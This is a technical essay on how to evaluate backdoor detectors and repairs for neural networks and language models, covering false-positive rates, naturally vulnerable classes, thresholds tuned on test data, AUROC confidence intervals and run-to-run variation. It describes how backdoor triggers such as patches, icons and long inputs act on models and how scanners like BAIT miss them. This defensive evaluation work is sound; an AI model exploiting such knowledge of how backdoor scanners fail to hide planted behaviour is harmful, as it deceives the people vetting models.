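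Trying many triggers can also cause more false alarms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, tested TrojAI image classifiers by pasting coloured squares onto clean images and counting how many squares changed the model's answer. Each extra round used another random colour. Detection accuracy rose up to four rounds and then fell because false positives accumulated.

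### Published rates for image classifiers

Measured FPRs are far below those in the table. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi et al., 2025) compares detectors on four datasets with 10 to 43 classes and six types of backdoor. Neural Cleanse has an FPR between 0% and 5% in all 24 combinations.

The difference may arise partly because real trigger sizes are neither independent nor normally distributed. But the FPR is exactly 5% in ten of the 24 combinations and never higher, and the other detectors in the comparison also stay at or below 5%. Most of these figures come from an earlier paper, whose authors probably set each detector's threshold to keep the FPR within 5%. If so, the figures don't measure how often Neural Cleanse raises false alarms at its usual cutoff of 2.

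The low false positive rates also came with very low true positive rates for some attacks. For CIFAR-10 backdoors that affected images from only one class, Neural Cleanse flagged 7% of the backdoored models and 5% of the clean ones when the trigger was a patch. When the trigger was a faint overlay, it flagged 2% of the backdoored models and 4% of the clean ones, so a flagged model was slightly less likely to have a backdoor than an unflagged one.

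Popovic and colleagues' own detector, DeBackdoor, searches for a trigger that works on more than 95% of images and flags the model if it finds one, without comparing classes with each other. For warping triggers, the best trigger it found on clean models had an average success score between 29% and 48%, depending on the dataset, compared with at least 97.8% on backdoored models. This gap makes the exact threshold much less important than it is for the anomaly index.

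### Natural vulnerabilities

DeBackdoor's AUROC fell from 1.0 to 0.9 for patch triggers on handwritten digits. Its search allowed patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels on 28 by 28 images, which is large enough to redraw the digit, so it could find a successful "trigger" for many clean models by turning other digits into an 8. Whenever DeBackdoor named the wrong target class for a backdoored model in this test, it named 8.

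Clean models trained on two other datasets also had one class that the search favoured. Popovic and colleagues call such classes naturally vulnerable, because small changes can make other images resemble them. If the same class is an outlier in every clean model, a detector that looks for outliers will keep raising the same false alarm.

In language models too, some ordinary words strongly affect the output even without a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards a "positive" verdict on a review. A detector that searches for words with a strong effect has to exclude these ordinary words, or it will report them as triggers.

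Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that several TrojAI detectors misclassified. They took each team's best detector in a round and counted a model as flagged if its score was above 0.5. A clean model became a "natural vulnerability candidate" if at most half of these detectors classified it correctly.

| TrojAI round | Candidates | Clean models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 50 | 14% |
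| 2 | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| 3 | 11 | 144 | 8% |
| 4 | 6 | 144 | 4% |
| 5 | 36 | 252 | 14% |
| 6 | 16 | 240 | 7% |
| 7 | 8 | 192 | 4% |
| 8 | 7 | 180 | 4% |
| 9 | 22 | 216 | 10% |
| 10 | 8 | 72 | 11% |
| 11 | 1 | 108 | 1% |
| 12 | 2 | 60 | 3% |

In nine of the 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were candidates. Over all 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean models were candidates, or 7%.

Some candidates could have been flagged by chance. If four teams each had a false-positive rate of 10% and their errors were independent, at least two would flag any given clean model about 5% of the time. To look for a common cause, the experimenters compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models, each group the same size as the set of candidates.

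In round 4, the strength of adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed inputs, was the one setting that stood out. Most of the candidates had received the strongest version. Adversarial training stood out again in round 5, and half of the candidates were trained on just one of the 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. Either models trained on that dataset have real weaknesses, or the detectors couldn't handle them.

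These patterns didn't appear in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no false alarms. The experimenters also tested each setting separately for significance at the 95% level. With 20 settings, one would be expected to pass by chance, just as some class in a clean model often passes the cutoff of the anomaly index. The link with adversarial training is more convincing because it recurred.

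### Whether such a flag is an error

Zhang and colleagues found that their detector's errors on TrojAI models were mainly false positives. They suspected that the flagged models were "fake" benign ones that had acquired "natural" trojans in ordinary training, because the models responded to pasted triggers almost exactly as backdoored models did. Popovic and colleagues go further and treat any trigger with a high success rate as a backdoor vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental, which would make the flag correct and the "clean" label misleading.

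In their study of image classifiers, Reese and colleagues avoid the term "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model. They also tested whether natural weaknesses had distorted the program's scores, by searching for patches that would make each of the round 11 traffic-sign models misclassify signs and comparing the results for clean and backdoored models.

Large patches often worked on both clean and backdoored models. A 48-by-48-pixel patch in the background of a 256-by-256 image could act as the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign itself were most similar to the planted triggers. On some backdoored models, these had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%, but many were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. Excluding these rediscoveries, no small patch on a sign had an ASR above 80%, while planted triggers nearly always worked. Reese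 and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses are a different and milder problem, and that they didn't appear to interfere with the metrics.

That conclusion is well supported for round 11 but not for the whole program. Round 11 had only one natural vulnerability candidate among its 108 clean models, the lowest share of any round. A test in round 5, which had 36 candidates, would have given more evidence about why detectors flag clean models. Reese and colleagues suggest scoring each clean model for natural weaknesses and checking whether detectors flag high-scoring models more often, but they haven't yet done this.

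Whether a natural weakness, one that nobody planted, counts as a false alarm depends partly on why the model is being tested. If an organisation wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, flagging such a weakness is a false alarm and could lead to a false accusation. If it wants to know whether the model is safe to use, a small sticker that reliably causes errors is a problem even if nobody planted the weakness. When a detector recovers a trigger, the owner can check whether it causes errors by trying it on new images. The owner can't do this if the detector only reports unusual weights.

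Every flag on a model without a planted backdoor should count towards the detector's false positive rate. If testers could reclassify false alarms as natural trojans after seeing the results, they could report a rate near zero for almost any detector. They can report separately how many of the flagged clean models had a trigger that worked.

### Clean models trained in a different way

Clean models can also cause false alarms because they were trained differently from the models used to set the threshold. Khilar's weight-reading detector raised no false alarms within one training recipe, but it flagged two of six clean models because those two were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

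The detector subtracts a trusted clean model's weight changes from those of the suspicious model, then compares the result with differences between pairs of clean models. If the suspicious model has changed very little, the result is mostly the trusted model's changes. This probably made the two slowly trained models look abnormal.

The 33% FPR in this experiment depends on the mix of clean models tested. It was 0% for the four models trained with the usual recipe and 100% for the two trained with the slower one, though these samples are small. If a tenth of the clean models on a download site were trained with the slower recipe, and the detector flagged all of those but no other clean models, the FPR would be 10%. If 1% of all models on the site had backdoors and the TPR were 100%, only about 9% of the flagged models would have backdoors.

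Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms. It is a sensible correction for a difference in size, but Khilar tested it on the same six clean models that had revealed the problem. Rescaling may not help when the recipes differ in other ways, such as training data or adversarial training, which TrojAI's results linked to false alarms.

A false positive rate (FPR) needs a description of how the testers trained the clean models. A test set closer to real use would include clean models from several sources, with different learning rates, datasets and training lengths. Testers could then report the FPR for each group, since a single average could hide a training setup for which the detector flags every clean model.

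### Scanners for language models

Recent scanners for language models have raised few outright false alarms, but they were tested on very few clean models. The Microsoft scanner described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* flagged none of 13 clean models. A scanner with a true false positive rate of 5% would have about an even chance of the same result.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents a scanner with three verdicts: "backdoored", "suspicious" and "clean". An early test used three backdoored models and five clean ones. The scanner labeled all five clean models "suspicious" and none "backdoored".

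| Scanner | Clean models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13 | 0 |
| Khilar, before rescaling | 6 | 2 |
| Khilar, after rescaling | 6 | 0 |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 5 | 0 "backdoored", 5 "suspicious" |

The last scanner's FPR is 0% if only the verdict "backdoored" counts as a positive and 100% if "suspicious" counts too. The second figure is more relevant to an organisation that examines suspicious models by hand, because it would have had to examine every clean model in the test. The scanner labelled one clean model, Phi-2, "suspicious" because of an anomaly involving "calc.exe", the Windows calculator program. Two others had anomalies involving special tokens, the markers that structure a model's input. The scanner did not label these models "backdoored" because it found nothing in them it could classify as a harmful action.

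This test was also part of the scanner's development. The scanner's designers found that broad matching of suspicious patterns had caused false alarms, including one on a harmless tutorial about base64, a common way of encoding data as text. They changed the rules for combining evidence in response, so results on the models used for development probably understate the false positive rate on new ones.

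The FPR of a language-model scanner can also depend on what the model writes. BAIT, another scanner, starts the model's reply with each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If one of these leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt, BAIT treats that continuation as a likely backdoor target. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested BAIT on models with a backdoor that long inputs switch on. BAIT flagged none of the clean comparison models, but it also missed the backdoored ones, so its 0% FPR had no practical value in that test.

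*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports both false positives and missed backdoors when BAIT scans models that write code, and attributes them to the structured nature of code. The paper proposes a rival scanner, CodeScan, so its authors had a reason to look for BAIT's weaknesses, but the explanation fits how BAIT works. BAIT looks for text that a model continues in the same way for many different requests, and a clean coding model may well do this with a standard opening line.

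## Choosing the threshold or setting at which a defence is scored

An organisation that checks thousands of mostly clean models can tolerate only a low false-positive rate. AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores above a random clean one, doesn't show how many backdoored models a detector finds at that rate.

Suppose detector A scores 80% of backdoored models above every clean one and mixes the other 20% evenly with the clean models. Detector B scores 10% of clean models above every backdoored one, and the other 90% below every backdoored one. Their AUROCs are the same:

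AUROC of A = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

AUROC of B = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged at 1% FPR | 80% | 0% |
| Backdoored models flagged at 10% FPR | 82% | 100% |

If 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, detector A can find 80 of them without any false alarms. Detector B flags 990 clean models before it finds any backdoors, and then it finds all 100. Most organisations would prefer A, but one that must catch every backdoor might choose B and accept the 990 extra inspections.

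Real detectors can differ just as much. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, tested filters for AI agents that operate a phone by looking at the screen and tapping. One trigger was an icon at a random position, which the backdoored agent then tapped. Against this trigger, their own filter, IDEA, had an AUROC of 0.991, and a simpler filter that looks for unusual internal activity had 0.989. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of clean steps, IDEA caught 96.2% of the successful attacks and the simpler filter caught 53.2%. When the trigger was a pop-up banner, a third filter, IBD-PSC, had an AUROC of 0.895 but caught only 2.6% of the attacks, much like detector B.

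### The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate

A direct solution is to fix a low false-positive rate (FPR) and report the true-positive rate (TPR) there. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for this metric in privacy research and noted that many areas of computer security already design methods around low FPRs. They studied attacks that guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. One simple attack guessed right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of records it rated most likely to be training data. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 0%.

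Carlini and colleagues object to AUROC because more than half of this attack's score came from FPRs above 50%, where no attacker would use it. They recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the low rates. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), recent work on membership inference uses FPRs of 1% or less.

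Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR, so it covers a range of low FPRs instead of a single one. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports it alongside the TPR at a low FPR, on the grounds that summarizing the whole range is more stable. If the range ends at 1%, dividing the area by 0.01 gives the average TPR over the range, which is 80.1% for detector A and 0% for detector B. Random scores would give 0.5%.

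The tester should choose the FPR before seeing any results, because the ranking of defences can depend on it. When the attack used a faint picture spread over the whole screen, IDEA caught slightly more attacks than the simpler filter at a target FPR of 1% (89.8% versus 89.1%), but far fewer at 0.5% (56.9% versus 71.3%).

When missing a backdoor is worse than raising a false alarm, the tester can fix the share of missed backdoors instead. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes this for privacy tests. If detectors may miss at most 1% of backdoored models, detector A can clear only 5% of clean models, while detector B can clear 90%.

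### Thresholds chosen on the test models

Many papers report accuracy, F1 or DER at the threshold that gave the best result on the test set. A user who doesn't know which models or inputs are backdoored can't find that threshold, so they should expect worse results than those reported.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* sets each detector's threshold to maximise accuracy on the evaluation models, 18 clean and 18 backdoored in each setting, so that every method operates at its best possible point. This applies the same rule to every detector, but it makes poor ones look better than they are. In one setting, an older detector based on disagreement between two parts of the model had an accuracy of 58.33%, even though its AUROC was 0.40, which is worse than random scores.

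For example, suppose a detector gives random scores to two backdoored models (B) and two clean ones (C). The six possible orderings are equally likely. The table shows each ordering from highest to lowest score, with the threshold that gives the best accuracy.

| Ordering | Best threshold | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B B C C | Flag the top two | 100% | 1.00 |
| B C B C | Flag the top one or top three | 75% | 0.75 |
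| B C C B | Flag the top one | 75% | 0.50 |
| C B B C | Flag the top three | 75% | 0.50 |
| C B C B | Flag none, the top two or all | 50% | 0.25 |
| C C B B | Flag none or all | 50% | 0.00 |
| **Average** | | **71%** | **0.50** |

The detector knows nothing about the models, but its average accuracy is 71%. The accuracy can never fall below 50%, because flagging nothing is always one of the options, while lucky orderings raise it. AUROC averages 0.50, as it should. For n models of each kind and N possible orderings, the average is:

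Average best accuracy = 1/2 + (4ⁿ / N − 1) / (4n)

With 18 models of each kind, random scores would reach 59% accuracy on average, so the older detector's 58.33% is no evidence that it works. With 100 of each, the average would be 54%. The gain from choosing the threshold is smaller for better detectors and zero for a perfect ranking, so it can't explain the 96.99% average accuracy of DistScan, the paper's own detector. The paper's appendix also tests thresholds chosen from clean models only.

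Settings other than the threshold can also fit the test set too closely. DistScan, for example, ignores predictions below a confidence cutoff. On one dataset and model design, its accuracy was 95.37% with a cutoff of 0.0005 but 67.59% with 0.001. The paper adopts 0.0005 after comparing five cutoffs, apparently on the same models used for its main results. AUROC doesn't remove this bias, because the cutoff changes the scores themselves. In 18 further settings with other attacks and model designs, DistScan's mean AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.97 in the original 12. Harder attacks may account for part of that drop.

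*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports how well a filter called TeCo works with both ideal and practical thresholds. TeCo damages each incoming image in 15 ways, such as blur or fog, and records how severe each kind of damage must be to change the model's answer. These severities tend to be similar for a clean image and more varied for a triggered one, so TeCo flags an image if their standard deviation is above a threshold.

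The main results give the best F1 score over all thresholds, which Liu and colleagues use to measure each filter's "optimal performance". F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The paper's F1 scores seem to be ordinary accuracies, because the two are identical wherever it reports both for the same test. They can therefore be compared with the accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for thresholds a user could set.

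| How the threshold was set | TeCo's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best for each attack, using the test labels | 94% |
| Average score of 50 clean images | 89% to 91% |
| Always 1, with no data | 79% |

A threshold chosen using the correct answers scored 3 to 5 percentage points higher than one based on 50 clean images, and 15 points higher than the fixed threshold.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compares filters with repairs, so it needs to score both the same way. When a filter rejects an input, the paper counts a failed attack if the input has the trigger and an error if it is clean. A repaired model has one ASR and one clean accuracy, but a filter has a different pair at every threshold. The paper picks the threshold with the greatest DER, which increases as ASR falls and decreases as accuracy falls, to balance the two aims and make the comparison fair.

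Finding the threshold with the greatest DER requires triggered inputs, which a user doesn't have. The choice can matter a lot for a mediocre filter. Suppose a model is 90% accurate, its backdoor always works, and the filter catches 90% of triggered inputs at an FPR of 20% but only 40% at an FPR of 5%:

DER at 20% FPR = (0.90 − 0.18 + 1) / 2 = 0.86

DER at 5% FPR = (0.40 − 0.045 + 1) / 2 = 0.68

A tester who picked the greatest DER would report 0.86, even if the user could tolerate rejecting at most 5% of clean inputs. A filter can also always score 0.5 by rejecting nothing. None of the filters in the paper's main results scored lower, whereas the repair ABL scored 0.124 against one attack. The comparison among filters is fairer because each used its best threshold. The paper's best method for inputs that arrive one at a time averaged 0.928, and STRIP, the filter that blends images, averaged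 0.833. In practice, the paper suggests setting the threshold to give a chosen FPR, such as 5%, on trusted data.

### Setting the threshold on clean models

A sound test of a detector has four steps:

1. Decide what FPR is tolerable.
2. Score a set of clean models, and set the threshold so that no more than this share of them would be above it.
3. Freeze the threshold and every other setting.
4. Report the TPR and FPR on new backdoored and clean models.

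The second step needs no backdoored models, so a user could follow the same procedure. The tester still has to measure the FPR at the end, because a threshold that flags 5% of one set of clean models may flag a different percentage of another.

The number of clean models limits how low the target false-alarm rate can be. Suppose the tester has n clean models and sets the threshold at their highest score. A new clean model from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 models, so the chance that it scores highest and causes a false alarm is 1 / (n + 1). A target of 5% therefore needs at least 19 clean models, and a target of 1% needs at least 99.

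These rates are averages over many possible sets of clean models, and a particular set can give a much worse threshold. With 19 clean models, the chance that the true FPR is above 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. Kou and colleagues divided their clean data at random 20 times and saw this kind of variation. At a target of 1%, IDEA's overall FPR was between 0.6% and 0.8%, depending on the attack, but one division gave 2.3%.

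Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, add a safety margin for filters. If α is the tolerable FPR, n the number of clean inputs and δ the accepted risk of exceeding α, the threshold must satisfy:

Share of clean inputs above the threshold = α − √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 clean inputs, the number Xian and colleagues use by default, and a δ of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. Guaranteeing at most 5% false alarms then requires a threshold that only 0.7% of the clean inputs exceed. Guaranteeing at most 1% would require more than 18,000 clean inputs. The margin protects users from an unlucky sample, but it also makes the filter miss more attacks.

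A filter may also need a new threshold for each model. Liu and colleagues found that TeCo flagged about 55% of clean images on a clean traffic-sign model when they used thresholds from backdoored models. They suggest that such a high rate could be a sign that a model is clean.

For detectors that judge whole models, clean models are harder to obtain than clean inputs. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) trains its own on a small set of clean data. It adds random noise to images and measures how strongly one class dominates the model's answers. Xiang, Xiong and Li compared thresholds set from these clean models with thresholds chosen using the test labels to maximise TPR at an FPR of 5%. They call this use of labels "unrealistic supervision".

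| How the threshold was set | Average TPR | FPR on GTSRB | FPR on SVHN | FPR on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the test labels | 89.4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| On 100 clean models | 77.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, ignoring the highest 10% of scores | 86.1% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Same, ignoring the highest 20% of scores | 88.9% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Using the labels raised the average TPR by 12 points. Part of that gain comes from allowing more false alarms, since the threshold set from clean models flagged none of the clean test models. That threshold was too strict because the experimenters' clean models were trained on less data than the test models and tended to score higher.

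Ignoring the highest scores corrects for this, but it overcorrected on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues aimed for an FPR of 5%, and ignoring a fifth of the scores raises their theoretical FPR limit for large samples to 24%. A user would have to decide how many scores to ignore without knowing which choice works best.

The same experiments show why a table of TPRs should also list the FPRs. Xiang and colleagues used the test labels to hold two older detectors, including K-Arm, to an FPR of 5%. They did not adjust Neural Cleanse, which flagged between 20% and 40% of the clean models. Its average TPR of 67.8% is therefore not comparable with K-Arm's 82.8%, and would probably have been lower at an FPR of 5%.

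The detector's formula also has to be frozen before the final test. Kou and colleagues chose IDEA's scoring formula after seeing earlier results on the five attacks in their main test. They then froze the code and tested it on two backdoored models that they had not used to develop it. At a target FPR of 1%, IDEA detected 97.5% of the successful attacks on one model and 88.3% on the other, with measured FPRs of 0.9% and 0.8%.

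IDEA had the highest average TPR in the main test, but it came first on neither of the two new models. On one, the simpler filter caught 99.8% and IDEA caught 97.5%. On the other, an earlier version of IDEA's formula did best, catching 94.8%. But the simpler filter caught only 30.1% on the second model, and the earlier formula caught only 22.8% on the first, so IDEA was the most consistent of the three.

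### Choosing the settings of a repair

A defender has to choose the settings of a repair without seeing the ASR, because measuring it requires the trigger. A tester who knows the trigger can try several settings on each attack and report the best. Suppose a repair leaves these attack success rates:

| Learning rate | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 60% | 40% | 35% |
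| Medium | 30% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| High | 45% | 35% | 5% | 28% |
| Best for each attack | 5% | 10% | 5% | 7% |

A paper that reported the last row would give an average ASR of 7%, but no single learning rate brings that average below 28%. Even choosing the high rate uses the test results. The problem is worse for repairs that are very sensitive to their settings, such as the pruning repairs that Wu and colleagues tested.

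One solution is to tune the repair on practice attacks, freeze its settings and then test it on different attacks. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) does roughly this, testing its new attack against repairs that earlier researchers had tuned on a *BadNets* patch. The experimenters weakened one of these repairs, fine-pruning, because it lowered clean accuracy by more than their 2% limit. A defender could make the same adjustment, since it requires only clean data.

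Defence settings tuned on an old attack may be too weak for a new one, which would make the new attack look stronger than it is. The experimenters checked this for fine-tuning and fine-pruning and found that further tuning brought no significant improvement. They also found that the repairs' effectiveness rose roughly in line with how much of the model's accuracy they were allowed to sacrifice.

*Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) describes a repair that reconstructs a range of possible triggers and retrains the model on them. The right value for one of its settings depends on the strength of the attack, and a poor value can make the reconstructed triggers miss the real one. Because a defender can't know the right value, the repair combines several versions with different values. The combination doesn't always beat the best single version, but a defender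 can use it without knowing which version is best.

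## Sample size, repeated runs and averages

Even when a tester fixes every setting in advance, a score depends partly on chance. Another set of clean models might include one that the detector flags, and another training run might produce a backdoor that the repair can't remove. Testers often compute a false-positive rate (FPR) from only a few models. They usually compute an attack success rate (ASR) from thousands of inputs, but often on a single trained model.

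### How low a false-positive rate a test can show

Suppose a detector flags none of n clean models. If its true FPR is p and its errors on different models are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest FPR that remains plausible, a one-sided bound with 95% confidence:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

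| Clean models, none flagged | Upper bound on FPR | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | Khilar's detector after rescaling |
| 13 | 21% | Microsoft's scanner |
| 50 | 5.8% | |
| 96 | 3.1% | *EntropyScan* |
| 299 | 1.0% | |

If a detector flags none of n clean models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate (FPR) is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing that the FPR is below 1% therefore takes 299 clean models without a false alarm. If the detector flags one model, the tester needs 473 in total. Showing an FPR below 0.1%, which would matter to an organisation that checks mostly clean models, takes almost 3,000 without a false alarm.

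Few test sets are that large. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI's test sets had between 12 and 504 models. The largest had 252 clean models, so even a detector that flagged none of them could have a true FPR of 1.2%.

A few false alarms on a small set are just as hard to interpret. Before rescaling, Khilar's detector flagged two of six clean models, which is consistent with any FPR from 4% to 78% (a two-sided 95% interval). Small sets also make the true-positive rate (TPR) uncertain. The Microsoft scanner's TPR of 87.8% has a 95% interval of 74% to 96%. All these ranges apply only to models trained like the ones in the test.

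### The standard error of AUROC

AUROC compares every backdoored model with every clean one, so 50 models of each kind give 2,500 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because one badly scored clean model can spoil up to 50 of them. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error that allows for this. They wrote about doctors rating medical images, but the formula works for any ranking. For an AUROC of A, with B backdoored and C clean models, it is:

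SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (B − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (C − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (B × C)}

Q₁ is the chance that two random backdoored models both score above a random clean one. Q₂ is the chance that one random backdoored model scores above two random clean ones. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the choice of distribution makes little difference to the standard error. They suggest using exponential distributions, which give simple formulas and slightly cautious results:

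Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. With 50 models of each kind, the standard error is:

SE = √[(0.09 + 49 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426) / 2,500] = 0.032

The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 0.96, about two standard errors either way. Treating the 2,500 pairs as independent would have given a standard error of only 0.006. With 6 models of each kind, the standard error is 0.098 and the interval runs from 0.71 to 1.09. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the symmetric interval isn't valid for a test this small.

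Differences between detectors are even harder to establish. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 positive and 176 negative cases for each method. In TrojAI's first round, the two best teams had AUROCs of 0.971 and 0.920 on 100 holdout models. If half of those models were clean, the standard errors are 0.017 and 0.029, and the gap between the teams is only about 1.5 times its standard error. Both teams' detectors ran on the same models, though, so a paired comparison could give a clearer answer by cancelling out some of the chance variation in how difficult the models were.

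### A perfect AUROC

When A is 1, every term in the formula is zero, so the standard error is zero even with one model of each kind. The formula therefore understates the uncertainty in a perfect score. Hanley and McNeil recommend an exact, asymmetric interval when a test is likely to produce only a few wrongly ordered pairs.

The reasoning behind the FPR bound also works here. A tester can look for the lowest true AUROC that would still produce a perfect ranking 5% of the time. With exponential scores, n models of each kind and r = (1 − A)/A, the chance of a perfect ranking is:

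[1 / (1 + nr)] × [2 / (2 + nr)] × … × [n / (n + nr)]

With 6 backdoored and 6 clean models, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would rank them perfectly about a quarter of the time. The chance falls to 5% when the true AUROC is 0.78, so a perfect score on 12 models shows only that the true AUROC is probably above 0.78. With 50 models of each kind, a perfect score raises that bound to 0.985.

One detector built by Bhasin and colleagues had an AUROC of 1.0 on a test set of six clean and six backdoored language models. This is good evidence that the detector does better than chance, since random scores would rank all six backdoored models above all six clean ones only once in 924 tries on average. But the test set is too small to give more than weak evidence that the detector is better than one with an AUROC of 0.90.

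Standard formulas for confidence intervals can also mislead when the sample is small. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, list which common methods still give a result at an AUROC of 1. Two of these are the Wilson interval and their own modified Wald interval with a small-sample correction. For 12 models, the Wilson interval starts at 0.76, while the modified Wald interval starts at 0.96, which is far too optimistic. Their simulations covered 40 to 200 cases, so they didn't test either interval on a sample this small.

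Kottas and colleagues also found that several standard intervals are too narrow for small samples and high AUROCs. With 40 cases and a true AUROC of 0.9, three intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 90% of the time. The modified intervals from Kottas and colleagues, which use only the total number of cases, did much worse when one group was nine times as large as the other, containing the true value only 76% to 78% of the time. The groups in Lelle's test were almost as uneven, with 30 backdoored adapters and 4 clean ones.

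### Test inputs and training runs

For a single repaired model, the choice of test inputs usually adds little error to the ASR. With n independent triggered inputs and a success rate of p, the standard error is √[p(1 − p)/n]. An ASR of 5% on 9,000 images has a standard error of 0.23 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 4.5% to 5.5%. On 100 images, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

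That interval describes one model. If the tester retrained the backdoored model from a different random starting point, or repeated the repair with different clean images, the ASR might be very different. Suppose five such runs end with ASRs of 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 60%. The average is 16%, with a standard error of 11 points. More test images would hardly reduce this error, because nearly all of it comes from differences between the runs. A paper that reported only the first run would give an ASR of 2% and, with 9,000 images, a margin of error of about 0.3 points.

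Abad and colleagues measured this variation by running each defence ten times in one setting. They used CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 model and the *BadNets* attack, with 0.5% of the training data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A single run can therefore give a fair idea of how much a defence reduces clean accuracy, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the defence stops the attack.

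The defences may not be responsible for all of that variation. Abad and colleagues don't specify what changed between trials. If they retrained the backdoored model each time, the attack may have worked better in some trials than in others, especially with so little poisoned data. Ten undefended models trained the same way would show how much the attack varies. The result also comes from one attack on one dataset, so the fluctuations could be larger or smaller with other attacks or datasets.

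Abad and colleagues recommend repeating runs and reporting the average with a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation, the interquartile range or the coefficient of variation. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, works poorly for ASR. A repair with an average of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 point has a coefficient of 100%, while one with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points has a coefficient of 40%, although the first is far more dependable. The standard deviation can also mislead when most runs succeed and a few fail badly. In the example with five runs, it is 25 points, and a reader can't tell from "16% ± 25" that four of the runs ended below 10%. With ten runs or fewer, a paper can list every result.

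The survey's main experiments took more than 170 days of computing, so running each one ten times would have taken more than four and a half years. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a repair fails. If all ten succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same formula as for false alarms.

### What an average over attacks hides

Papers often average a repair's ASR over several attacks. In their 2023 paper on FT-SAM, Zhu and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.8% over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Only one of the ten results, 35.5%, was near that average. Five were between 1.2% and 10.8%, and four were between 65.9% and 93.9%. Fine-tuning almost completely stopped the BadNets and WaNet attacks but barely weakened the LF attack.

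The table summarises six of the repairs in that paper in different ways.

| Repair | Average ASR | Median ASR | Highest ASR | Attacks left below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.1% | 93.9% | 4 of 10 |
| ANP | 30.1% | 13.6% | 97.2% | 4 of 10 |
| NAD | 23.7% | 7.6% | 75.5% | 6 of 10 |
| ABL | 23.4% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 7 of 10 |
| I-BAU | 5.7% | 3.7% | 19.0% | 8 of 10 |
| FT-SAM | 2.5% | 2.2% | 4.9% | 10 of 10 |

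NAD and ABL have almost the same average ASR, but ABL reduced the ASR of seven attacks to below 1% and left two above 90%. It has the lowest median in the table and the highest single ASR. An attacker who knew the owner used ABL would choose one of the two attacks it doesn't stop, so the worst case is the most relevant figure for that owner.

The worst case can come from one unlucky training run, and it can only get worse as the tester adds attacks, so a thorough paper may look worse than a careless one. The share of attacks stopped is less sensitive to a single bad result, but it depends on the limit used to count an attack as stopped. I-BAU stopped eight of the ten attacks with a limit of 10% and all ten with a limit of 20%.

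An average also depends on which attacks the tester picked. If Zhu and colleagues had added four more patch attacks that fine-tuning reduced to 1.5%, fine-tuning's average would have fallen from 38.8% to 28.2%, with no change in the repair. An average is a reasonable forecast only if the test includes each kind of attack about as often as it occurs in practice, and nobody knows how often that is.

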